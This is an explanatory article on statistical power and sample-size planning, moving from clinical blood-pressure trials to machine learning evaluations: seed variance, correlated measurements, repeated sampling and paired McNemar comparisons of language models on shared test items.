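# Statistical power analysis for machine learning experiments: how sample sizes are planned, what the calculations assume, and where they fail

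## What does a power analysis calculate?

Statistical power analysis relates the size of a study to its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers mostly use it before collecting data, to decide how many observations they need. The method comes from mathematical statistics, psychologists popularised it, and clinical researchers now use it routinely to design trials. Sample size matters in machine learning too, because a small study often cannot show whether a one-percentage-point gap between two models reflects a real advantage or just the particular test questions and training runs that happened to be in the comparison.

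A clinical trial with two arms (groups of patients who receive different treatments) shows the calculation in its simplest form.

### Two kinds of error

The protocol *Effectiveness and mechanisms of isometric resistance exercise to reduce blood pressure* describes a trial of this type in a Chinese population. One group does isometric exercise, in which the muscles strain without moving a joint, and the other is the control. The outcome is the fall in systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

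Blood pressure changes by different amounts in different patients, so the averages of the two arms would differ somewhat even if the exercise did nothing. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is zero. Investigators reject it when the observed difference is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce.

Researchers can declare an effect when there is none. The significance level, α, is the probability of this error that they accept in advance, usually 5%. They can also miss an effect that exists, with probability β. Gogtay (2010), in *Principles of sample size calculation*, notes that trialists call the false positive the regulator's error and the miss the investigator's error. Power is 1 − β, the probability that the study produces a significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. The same trial can have nearly full power to detect a difference of 10 mmHg and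 hardly any to detect 1 mmHg, so a figure such as "80% power" is incomplete without the effect size.

### Deriving the formula

Variance measures how widely individual patients scatter around their average. Its square root, the standard deviation σ, is in the units of the outcome, and the exercise trial's investigators put it at about 10 mmHg. An average over n independent patients scatters much less than a single patient does: its variance is σ²/n. Subtracting one arm's average from the other's adds the two variances, so with n patients in each arm the difference has variance 2σ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one:

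SE = σ × √(2/n)

If the null hypothesis were true, the differences observed over many repetitions of the trial would follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one SE. About 95% of them would lie within 1.96 SE of zero. Investigators who accept α = 0.05 and look for a difference in either direction (a two-sided test) therefore declare an effect when the observed difference is more than 1.96 SE from zero.

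Now suppose that the exercise works and the true difference is δ. The curve keeps its shape but its centre moves to δ. For 80% power, 80% of the curve must lie beyond the line at 1.96 SE. A normal curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the centre has to sit 0.84 SE past the line:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

This ignores the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Putting in the expression for SE, squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of patients in each arm:

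n = 2Cσ²/δ², with C = (z for 1 − α/2 plus z for 1 − β)²

The z for a given probability is the value below which that share of the standard normal distribution lies. C, the planning constant, is about 7.85 for a two-sided α of 0.05 and 80% power. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for comparing two averages.

If the true difference in the exercise trial is 5 mmHg, then n = 2 × 7.85 × 100/25 = 62.8, or 63 patients per arm after rounding up. With 63 per arm, the standard error (SE) is 1.78 mmHg and the significance threshold is 3.49 mmHg, so a true difference of 5 mmHg is 0.85 SE above the threshold, as 80% power requires. A true difference of exactly 3.49 mmHg would reach significance only half the time, because the estimates would be centered on the threshold.

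The variance and the difference enter the formula only through the ratio δ/σ. This ratio is called Cohen's d, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, and the formula becomes 2C/d². In the exercise example, d is 5/10 = 0.5. *Cocoa-Rich Chocolate and Quality of Life in Postmenopausal Women* planned to detect a difference of 2.9 mmHg with a standard deviation of 5.8 mmHg, which also gives d = 0.5. It needed 70 women per group, which is the 63 from the exercise example plus an allowance for losing 10% of the women. Percentages have their own counterpart, Cohen's h, and paired tests use a different variance.

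*A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) lists 64 people per group for this effect. That figure is for the t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty from estimating σ with the same data. The correction adds only one person per group here, but it is proportionally much larger when there are only a few observations.

Stricter demands on either error raise C, and the sample grows with it:

| α (two-sided) | Power | C | People per arm at Cohen's d = 0.5 |
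|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 7.85 | 63 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 10.51 | 85 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 12.99 | 104 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 11.68 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 14.88 | 120 |

### Why small effects are expensive

The effect is squared in the formula, so halving it quadruples the required sample. This is because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the standard error takes four times as many patients. In the exercise protocol's planning table, the trial would need 44 patients per arm at 80% power for a true difference of 6 mmHg, 63 for 5 mmHg, 99 for 4 mmHg and 175 for 3 mmHg.

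The investigators chose 3 mmHg, the smallest change they considered clinically meaningful. Allowing for 10% dropout, they needed 195 people per arm, or 390 in total. Planning for 5 mmHg would have required only 140 in total, but the trial would then have had only about 39% power if the true difference was 3 mmHg.

### Turning the formula round

Any three of sample size, effect size, α and power determine the fourth, so Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, distinguishes four types of analysis, one for each unknown. Solving for α is rare, because researchers are reluctant to depart from 5%. Solving for power gives the probability that a given design will produce a significant result if the effect has the assumed size. Cohen (1990) recalls that with 30 people per group, a common size in psychology, this probability was 0.47 for an effect of Cohen's d = 0.5.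 A friend of his used 20 per group, which gave a power of 0.33. The friend got nonsignificant results, which were likely whether or not the effect existed, and used them to attack an important branch of psychoanalytic theory.

Solving for the effect gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size detects with the chosen power:

minimum detectable effect = σ × √(2C/n)

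With 30 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the smallest difference a trial can detect with 80% power is about 7.2 mmHg. *A sham-controlled randomised trial evaluating the safety, acceptability, and efficacy* of a nerve-stimulation treatment for hypertension planned for 42 people in the treated arm, to detect a change of 5.5 mmHg within that arm, and added 21 people who received a sham treatment. With these 63 people, the trial had 80% power to detect a difference of 8.4 mmHg between the arms, or 9.3 mmHg if a fifth of them dropped out or did not comply. It would probably have missed a real advantage of 5 mmHg over the sham.

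Researchers call this use of the formula, with the sample size already fixed, a sensitivity analysis. It suits anyone who has to work with the data at hand, such as a machine learning researcher with a ready-made test set. In trial guidance, the term can also mean recomputing the sample size under different assumptions. Neither calculation uses the difference the study eventually observes. Many statisticians reject the separate practice of computing power from that observed difference.

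### Where the method and its conventions come from

Power analysis goes back to papers that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1928 and 1933. R. A. Fisher had tested the null hypothesis against only the possibility that the effect was not zero, and Cohen explains that power can't be calculated without a more specific alternative. Neyman and Pearson used an exact alternative, which supplies the δ in the formula.

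Most researchers ignored statistical power for decades. Cohen's 1962 survey of the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology* found a mean power of 0.48 for medium-sized effects. *Statistical Power of Psychological Research* (1990) repeated the exercise with 6,155 tests in 221 articles from 1982, and found power of 0.17 for small effects, 0.57 for medium and 0.83 for large ones. Cohen also cites a review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer. Of the 54 articles they reviewed, two mentioned power and none calculated it. In seven of the studies, the researchers took a nonsignificant result as confirmation of their hypothesis, although the median power to detect a medium effect was 0.25.

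The convention of 80% power comes from Cohen. He judged that scientists regard a false positive as roughly four times as serious as a miss, which with α at 0.05 puts β at 0.20. He also thought that much higher power would often require more subjects than an investigator had the resources for. The ratio of β to α gives the relative seriousness that a design assigns to the two errors. An investigator who sets α at 0.001 and ends up with 10% power is treating a false positive as 900 times as serious as a miss. Cohen offered the 80% figure "with the hope that it will be ignored" by anyone who had reasons for another value.

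Cohen also introduced the labels small, medium and large for a d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. He meant a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, such as the difference in height between 14- and 18-year-old girls. The difference between 15- and 16-year-old girls is small. He recommended the labels only where no better basis existed, and Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018), in *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, call a target that rests solely on a standardised effect size a last resort. Their objection is sound, because an investigator who always plans for 0.5 gets 63 people per arm however precise the instrument is, and never has to say whether a difference of 5 mmHg would matter to a patient.

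### Why trials fix the sample in advance

Clinical investigators set the number of patients before enrolling the first one, and many funders and review boards require it. Hickey and colleagues give scientific, ethical and economic reasons for this. A trial that is too small may miss an important effect, having burdened its patients for little benefit. One that is too large exposes people needlessly and may find a statistically significant difference of no clinical use. Fixing the number also matters statistically, because investigators who check the results after every few patients and stop at the first significant one have a false positive rate above the α they announced. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for trial protocols, therefore calls for a complete description of the calculation in the protocol, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its counterpart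 for published results, calls for enough detail to let others replicate it.

A plan made in advance also makes a negative result easier to interpret. The review *Cardiovascular Protective Effects and Mechanisms of Action of Cacao* lists no overall effect on blood pressure in the chocolate trial, which had 71 women in one group and 66 in the other. Both groups were larger than the 63 that the formula requires. If the chocolate had lowered pressure by 2.9 mmHg, the trial would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting it, but an effect of 1 mmHg remains possible. The planned power applies only to blood pressure. For a difference of 6 points on a scale of self-rated health, the same women gave a power of 72%.

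### What the formula assumes

The formula, as stated for example in *A review and re-interpretation of a group-sequential approach to sample size re-estimation*, assumes that both arms have the same known variance. In practice, investigators estimate the variance from earlier studies or from a small preliminary experiment called a pilot study. An estimate that is too low makes the trial too small. If the standard deviation in the exercise example were 12 mmHg instead of 10, the trial would need 91 patients per arm, and with 63 its power would drop to about 65%.

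The formula also requires a stated effect, which no statistical procedure can supply. Cook and colleagues recommend a difference that is realistic or that matters to at least one stakeholder group, and they warn that pilot trials are usually too small to show what is realistic. In *Oculomotor rehabilitation after concussion in adults (ORCA)*, a feasibility study, the investigators used a difference of 10 points on a symptom questionnaire after consulting the questionnaire's creator, then repeated the calculation for 8 and 12 points. Lowering the difference from 10 to 8 points raises the required sample size by more than half. Power also falls when patients don't receive their assigned treatment, because the arms become more alike. Hickey and colleagues describe a heart surgery trial whose investigators planned for a death rate of 20% with two grafted chest arteries against 25% with one, but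 16.4% of the patients assigned to two arteries did not receive them.

Finally, the observations must be independent, since the variance of an average is σ²/n only when the error in one observation doesn't help predict the error in another. Sixty-three patients with one reading each can meet that condition. If an investigator takes ten readings from each of six patients and enters n = 60, the calculation will overstate the precision of the result, perhaps badly, because readings from the same patient are not independent. The same applies when patients come in groups, as in trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. For these designs, Cook and colleagues ask investigators to state the average group size and the correlation between members of a group, and to use both in the calculation.

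## What counts as a sample in a machine learning experiment?

The sample in the exercise trial was a group of patients, but a machine learning result depends on several samples at once. Suppose a team tries two ways of fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on data for a narrower purpose. On a 1,000-question test, one of the resulting models gets 76% and the other 73%. The scores would have been different with other test questions, other training examples, or another random seed, the number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. The team also chose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and a second search might have found different values. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a question can produce a different answer. Where people or other models grade the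 answers, the score also depends on the graders.

A researcher can enlarge any of these samples, and each supports a different claim:

| What the researcher has more of | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| Test items (n) | The score holds for other questions of the same kind |
| Training datasets | The method works on other data from the same source |
| Training runs (N) | The method gives this result with other seeds |
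| Hyperparameter searches | The method gives this result after someone tunes it afresh |
| Answers per question (K) | The score is the model's average, not the luck of one attempt |
| Raters | Other people, or other judge models, would give similar grades |

Raters matter only for some tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks (published sets of test items with a scoring method) and found that 13.0% used human ratings and 17.1% used language models as judges.

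### Finished models and training methods

A claim that one finished model beats another on a given kind of question is about two fixed models. The sample size that matters is therefore the number of test items, and further training runs are irrelevant. A company choosing between two commercial models, for example, doesn't need to know how a retrained version of either would have scored.

A claim that one training method beats another covers future models as well as the ones tested. Each trained model is therefore a single observation of its method, much as each patient is a single observation of a treatment, and increasing the sample size means training more models. If a team trains one model with each method and tests both on 100,000 questions, it will measure those two models very precisely but still have only one observation per method.

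In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish between a trained model and the procedure that produced it. Experiments with the language model BERT often relied on a single trained copy, so they released 25 copies with different starting weights and data order.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes what happens when a team overlooks variation between training runs. The team fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences they had been interpreting. The usual error bar for a test of that size, ±3.4 points, did not reflect this variation because it covers only the choice of questions.

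### How much each source contributes

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variance separately. Their five tasks were image classification, image segmentation, two kinds of text classification, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source, they trained with 200 different seeds while holding the other sources fixed.

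*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) reports that resampling the data produced the most variance. Each resampling run trained a model on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the one dataset available for the task, and tested it on the examples left over. Changing the weight initialisation generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. The effect of hyperparameter choice was measured by running 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three common search methods. The searches ended in different settings, which caused on average as much variance as initialisation did.

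The data result mixes two rows of the table, since each resampling changed both the training examples and the test items. A binomial model, which treats each test item as an independent toss of a biased coin, predicted the observed spread well on the three classification tasks checked, so most of the data variance probably came from the limited number of test items. The separate variances don't add up to the total, because the sources interact.

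### Why correlated measurements stop helping

The formula σ²/n for the variance of an average assumes independent measurements. Suppose instead that a researcher averages k measurements that each have variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ, so that its covariance is ρσ². The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

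σ²/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is the design effect, the amount by which correlation inflates the variance of the average. On the right-hand side, the second term shrinks towards zero as k grows, but the first does not depend on k. The variance therefore levels off at ρσ². Dividing k by the design effect gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally precise:

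| Measurements (k) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.98 | 1.35 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.35 |

If readings from the same patient had a correlation of 0.74, ten readings from each of six patients would give as much information as single readings from about eight different patients, not 60.

Scores in machine learning experiments are often correlated because the researcher performs some step only once. A common design is to search for good hyperparameters once, then train k times with the chosen settings, changing the seed each time. If those settings suit one seed or data split but are slightly poor for most others, all k scores shift by the same amount. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of differences between runs but does not remove the shift.

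Bouthillier and colleagues compared this design with an ideal one that repeats the search for every measurement. When they varied only the initialisation, which was the usual practice, even many runs were at best as precise as two ideal measurements, so ρ in the formula was at least about 0.5. Varying the data splits instead raised this limit to between two and ten ideal measurements, depending on the task. Varying everything except the search raised it to between two and 100, without requiring more training runs.

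Repeating the whole experiment, including the hyperparameter search, takes a lot of computing. With T trials per search, k ideal measurements need about k × T trainings, whereas a single search followed by k runs needs k + T. For k = 100, Bouthillier and colleagues put the computing time at 1,070 hours for the ideal design and 21 hours for the single search. They recommend accepting the single search and randomising everything else. This is sensible where searches take a lot of computing, but the standard deviation across seeds then leaves out variation from whatever the runs share. A researcher who enters it in the sample-size formula will plan too few runs for a claim about the method as a whole.

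### Newer measurements on language models

Researchers have since measured seed variance in language models, usually with only a few runs. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the variance they found ranges from small to troublesome. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Random initialisation, data shuffling or both could change benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, so he regards gains of about 2% at this scale as often due to chance. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. On BLiMP, a single test of grammar, the baseline runs in the same experiment differed by 1.6 points. Averaging over many tasks reduces the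 noise, which may explain part of the disagreement between these studies.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effects of initialisation and data order by training a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to settle the exact values, but the pattern agrees with the 2021 finding that initialisation and data order matter about equally and that their variances don't add.

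Fine-tuning can be noisier. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, mostly because one run was much worse than the other two, which were almost identical. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the variance across five seeds for a range of language tasks, including 18.2 for RTE, one of the two text tasks in the 2021 study, and 12.8 for COPA, a test of causal reasoning. The corresponding standard deviations are about 4.3 and 3.6 points. In *MLToolBench* (2026), by contrast, three runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a model with 35 billion parameters succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

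All three *MLToolBench* runs started from the same saved model, so they measure only the noise from the last stage. The pretraining seed can also change results substantially. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on artificial statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band, but after identical fine-tuning on a new task, the models' accuracy on combinations of cities absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

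They then fine-tuned some of these models repeatedly. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance among seven models chosen to span the range, and 73.6% among 43 models picked at random. The second estimate is fairer because deliberately choosing varied models exaggerates the differences. This share is ρ in the formula. At ρ = 0.74, ten fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent repetitions of the whole process. The task was artificial, and real models may vary less. But when Yang and Park fine-tuned ten public versions of the language model Pythia that differed only in seed, accuracy on a two-step reasoning task ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. A team that compares fine-tuning methods on one named base model can ignore this variance if it limits its claim to that model.

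Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the fluctuation of scores between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can indicate the noise between runs. It reports on 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. Both kinds of noise correlated strongly with the fluctuation over the last checkpoints of a run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). The method can identify noisy benchmarks without extra training. It is less suitable for estimating σ in a power calculation, because checkpoint fluctuation can correlate strongly with the noise between runs without equalling it, and all checkpoints of a run share one initialisation and one data order.

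*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports on 45 additional Pythia models, trained with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. With two or three runs per method, a team may miss such an outlier, or the outlier may dominate the average.

### Repeated answers to the same question

The correlated-average formula also shows how much a researcher gains by asking a finished model the same question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers:

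variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions/K)/n

More answers per question reduce only the part of the score's variance that comes from variation among answers to the same question. The correlation between two answers to the same question, ρ, is the between-question variance divided by the sum of the between-question and within-question variances. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the between-question variance is 1/12, the within-question variance is 1/6, and ρ is one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

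On real benchmarks, running a model repeatedly on the same problems can add little information. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 99 programming problems to 16 models and collected five answers per problem with each of two prompts. The median ρ, the correlation between a model's answers to the same problem, was 0.744. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so repetition had little randomness to remove. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by about 14% compared with a single run. The study used a setting that keeps randomness fairly low, and repetition would help more with a more random setting or more problems of middling difficulty.

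Repeating a test on the same items can also give a false impression of precision. For *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, researchers ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured. They warn against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because they leave out the larger source of uncertainty, the choice of items. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists other sources of uncertainty for a finished model, including hardware differences and the use of language models as judges.

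### The population behind the questions

The patients in a clinical trial represent a larger population with the same condition. Miller applies the same reasoning to a benchmark by assuming that its questions are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A model's score then estimates its underlying skill, and the standard error indicates how far that score might be from the model's average over the whole super-population.

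A researcher may instead care only about the benchmark itself. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives as examples a report on a published benchmark and a comparison of two models on the same problems. Repeating the test would use the same questions, so only the answers could vary. If a model always solves 500 of 1,000 questions and never solves the rest, its score on the fixed benchmark is always 50% and has no sampling error. As an estimate for the larger population of questions, the same 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

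The choice of what counts as a sample can change the conclusion considerably. When Zhou and colleagues treated five answers to each of 99 problems as 495 independent observations, the interval was about half as wide as it should be for conclusions about new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for conclusions about those 99 problems.

The objection to treating benchmark questions as a sample from a larger population is that they are rarely drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that 7.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed relied on random sampling alone, and 17.1% used it at least in part. Developers took whatever data was readily available for all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and for some of the items in another 27.0%. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's questions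 use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

This objection narrows the claim but does not invalidate the formula. If a team defines its population as the questions that the same people would have written in the same way, the standard error is a reasonable approximation. It does not account for the gap between those questions and the skill the team wants to measure, and adding items from the same source does not close that gap. Zhou and colleagues used the 100 most recent public problems from a programming website and later dropped one with missing answers, so they call it an idealisation to treat the problems as a sample from a larger population, and they also report results for the fixed benchmark.

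## How many test items are needed to tell two models apart?

Researchers comparing two finished models usually test both on the same items. This is a paired comparison, unlike the blood pressure trial, where each patient belonged to only one arm. The number of items needed depends on the accuracy gap the researchers want to detect and on how often the two models disagree.

### The four outcomes for each item

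Suppose that model A answers 81% of 1,000 items correctly and model B answers 79%. Every item falls into one of four cells:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 750 | 60 | 810 |
| Model A wrong | 40 | 150 | 190 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The 900 items that both models get right or both get wrong add the same amount to each score, so they don't affect the gap between the scores. The gap comes entirely from the 100 discordant items, which only one model gets right. The discordance rate d is 100/1,000, or 10%, and the accuracy gap δ is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points.

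In 1947 the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced a test that uses only the discordant items. If the two models were equally accurate in the long run, a discordant item would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Call b the number of items that only A gets right, and c the number that only B gets right. Under the null hypothesis b − c scatters around zero with a standard deviation of √(b + c), which gives the test statistic:

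z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 20/√100 = 2.0

This is just above 1.96, so the gap is significant at the 5% level. Many papers report the square of z instead and compare it with 3.84, the square of 1.96.

The two accuracies alone would not have shown whether the difference could be due to chance. If the models had disagreed on 300 items, with A right on 160 and B right on 140, the scores would still be 81% and 79%, but z would be 20/√300 = 1.15 and the researcher could not rule out chance.

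Some researchers use a slightly stricter version of the test, with a continuity correction that subtracts 1 from the size of b − c before squaring it. In the example, this lowers the squared statistic from 4.0 to 19²/100 = 3.61, which is no longer significant. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the correction to compare 19 models on pairs of sentences. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated five variants of the test on 500 items, with gaps chosen so that the power should be 0.80. The median power was 0.79 for the uncorrected version and 0.76 for the corrected one, and every variant's false positive rate was within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. The choice of variant matters mainly in borderline cases and in tests with so few discordant items that only an exact calculation is safe.

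### From the test to a number of items

To plan a comparison, score each item by the difference between the two models: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is δ. Their squares are 1 for discordant items and 0 for the rest, so the average square is d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is d − δ². The standard error of the measured gap is therefore √((d − δ²)/n), and for 80% power the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors, as in the clinical trial. Solving for n gives:

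n = C(d − δ²)/δ²

For accuracies of 81% and 79% and a discordance rate of 10%, n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 1,950 shared items. With only the 1,000 items in the table above, a true gap of 2 points is almost exactly at the significance threshold, so the power is about 52%.

Now suppose that each model gets its own, separately drawn items. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and the variances of the two models add up:

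n = C × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.21)/δ² = 7.85 × 0.3198/0.0004

This comes to about 6,280 items for each model, or some 12,550 in total, against 1,950 for the paired design.

The required number rises in proportion to the discordance rate and with the inverse square of the gap:

| Discordance rate (d) | Items for a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,917 | 974 | 429 |
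| 10% | 7,842 | 1,955 | 865 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,917 | 1,737 |
| 30% | 23,539 | 5,879 | 2,609 |

Kotawala also checked the formula on real data. For three pairs of language models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, he computed the required number of items, drew that many at random from the models' recorded answers, and ran McNemar's test. Over 1,000 repetitions per pair, the test was significant 79.6% to 82.7% of the time. He took the gap and the discordance rate from the same answers, so this shows that the arithmetic works when the inputs are right, but not how well a researcher could have guessed them beforehand.

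Counting only the discordant items, those on which the two models disagree, can help. If 60% of the disagreements favour the better model and 40% the other, the researcher needs about 196 disagreements, regardless of the total number of items. A split of 75 to 25 needs only about 31. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, uses 50 matched pairs of prompts to look for one-sided refusals, because the 30 originally planned could have revealed only flagrant cases. Even with 50 pairs, the test can detect a 3-to-1 asymmetry only if about 30 of them, or 60%, are discordant.

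### The detectable gap belongs to the comparison

When the test set already exists, the researcher can turn the formula round and ask what gap it can reveal. If the gap is small, δ² is tiny beside d and can be dropped:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

In the worked example, dropping δ² changes the required number only from 1,955 to 1,963.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, uses this formula and lists b, c and the detectable gap separately for every comparison. This is good practice because the detectable gap on a given test set depends on how often the two models disagree. On 1,000 items, it is 2.0 points for two models that disagree on 5% of the items and 4.9 points for two that disagree on 30%.

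*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tried three prompts on each model. RVL-CDIP is a collection of scanned documents that models have to sort into types. With 38,377 documents, the paired differences between prompts were precise to about ±0.35 percentage points. With a second set of 1,001 documents, they were precise to between ±1.2 and ±2.4 points. Most of the loss in precision comes from having fewer documents, but sample size cannot explain the twofold spread within the smaller set, because every comparison there used the same 1,001 documents.

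### Why pairing saves so many items

Some questions are easy or hard for nearly every model. If a researcher tests two models on separate sets of questions, one model may get more easy questions by chance, and averaging out that difference takes thousands of items. If both models answer the same questions, an easy question raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so the effect of question difficulty mostly cancels when the scores are compared.

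Algebraically, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores move together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In the example, the covariance is the share of items that both models get right, minus the share they would both get right if their successes were unrelated: 0.75 − 0.81 × 0.79 = 0.110. The variance of the difference is then 0.3198 − 0.2202 = 0.0996, the same as d − δ². If the models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of the items, and pairing would not reduce the number of items needed.

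When the two accuracies are close, the paired design needs about 1 − ρ times as many items per model as the unpaired one, where ρ is the correlation between the models' scores on the same item. In the example ρ is 0.69, so pairing cuts the number to just under a third. Kotawala computed the number of items each design needs for 40 comparisons between openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pairing reduced the number by a median factor of 2.15, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39.

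Pairing does not always reduce the number of items needed. Two models with accuracies of 81% and 79% could disagree on as many as 40% of the items if they never failed on the same one. Pairing would then require about 7,840 items, more than the unpaired design. This is unlikely in practice, and Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models.

A researcher who collects paired data but applies a test for separate samples loses the saving. On the 1,000-item table above, such a test gives z = 1.12 instead of 2.0. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* calls an unpaired test on shared documents both invalid and less powerful. It is invalid because it assumes the two sets of scores are independent. When the scores are positively correlated, the test overstates the standard error, so the usual error is to miss a real difference rather than report a false one.

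Pairing also requires the answers to individual items. A reader who knows only that two models scored 81% and 79% can work out that they disagree on somewhere between 2% and 40% of the items, which is too wide a range to be useful. Miller suggests that authors publish the correlation between models alongside the scores. A reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the two ordinary ones:

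SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × ρ)

### Graded scores and repeated answers

McNemar's test needs one right-or-wrong result per model and item. Many benchmarks give partial credit, and a researcher may also ask each model the same question several times. Miller covers both cases with one formula:

n = C(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

- The gap δ is now a difference between average scores, and C is the usual planning constant.
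- σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' variances within questions, which come from the randomness of their answers.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that the researcher collects from each model per question.
- ω² measures how much the true gap varies from question to question. Let x_A be the score that model A would average on a question over endless attempts, and x_B the same for model B. Then ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B).

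The covariance term makes this a formula for paired data. When each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, the terms in brackets sum to d − δ², so the McNemar calculation is a special case of this formula.

In a worked example, Miller calculates how many questions are needed to detect a gap of 3 points. Setting ω² to 1/9 and both σ² terms to zero gives 7.85 × (1/9)/0.0009, or 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000.

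The value of 1/9 for ω² is a mistake. Miller assumes that both models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives each a variance of 1/12, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. The formula for ω² then gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. With ω² = 1/12, the answer would be 727 questions. The sample-size formula is unaffected, and 969 is the right answer for ω² = 1/9.

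### Why 1,000 questions is no general rule

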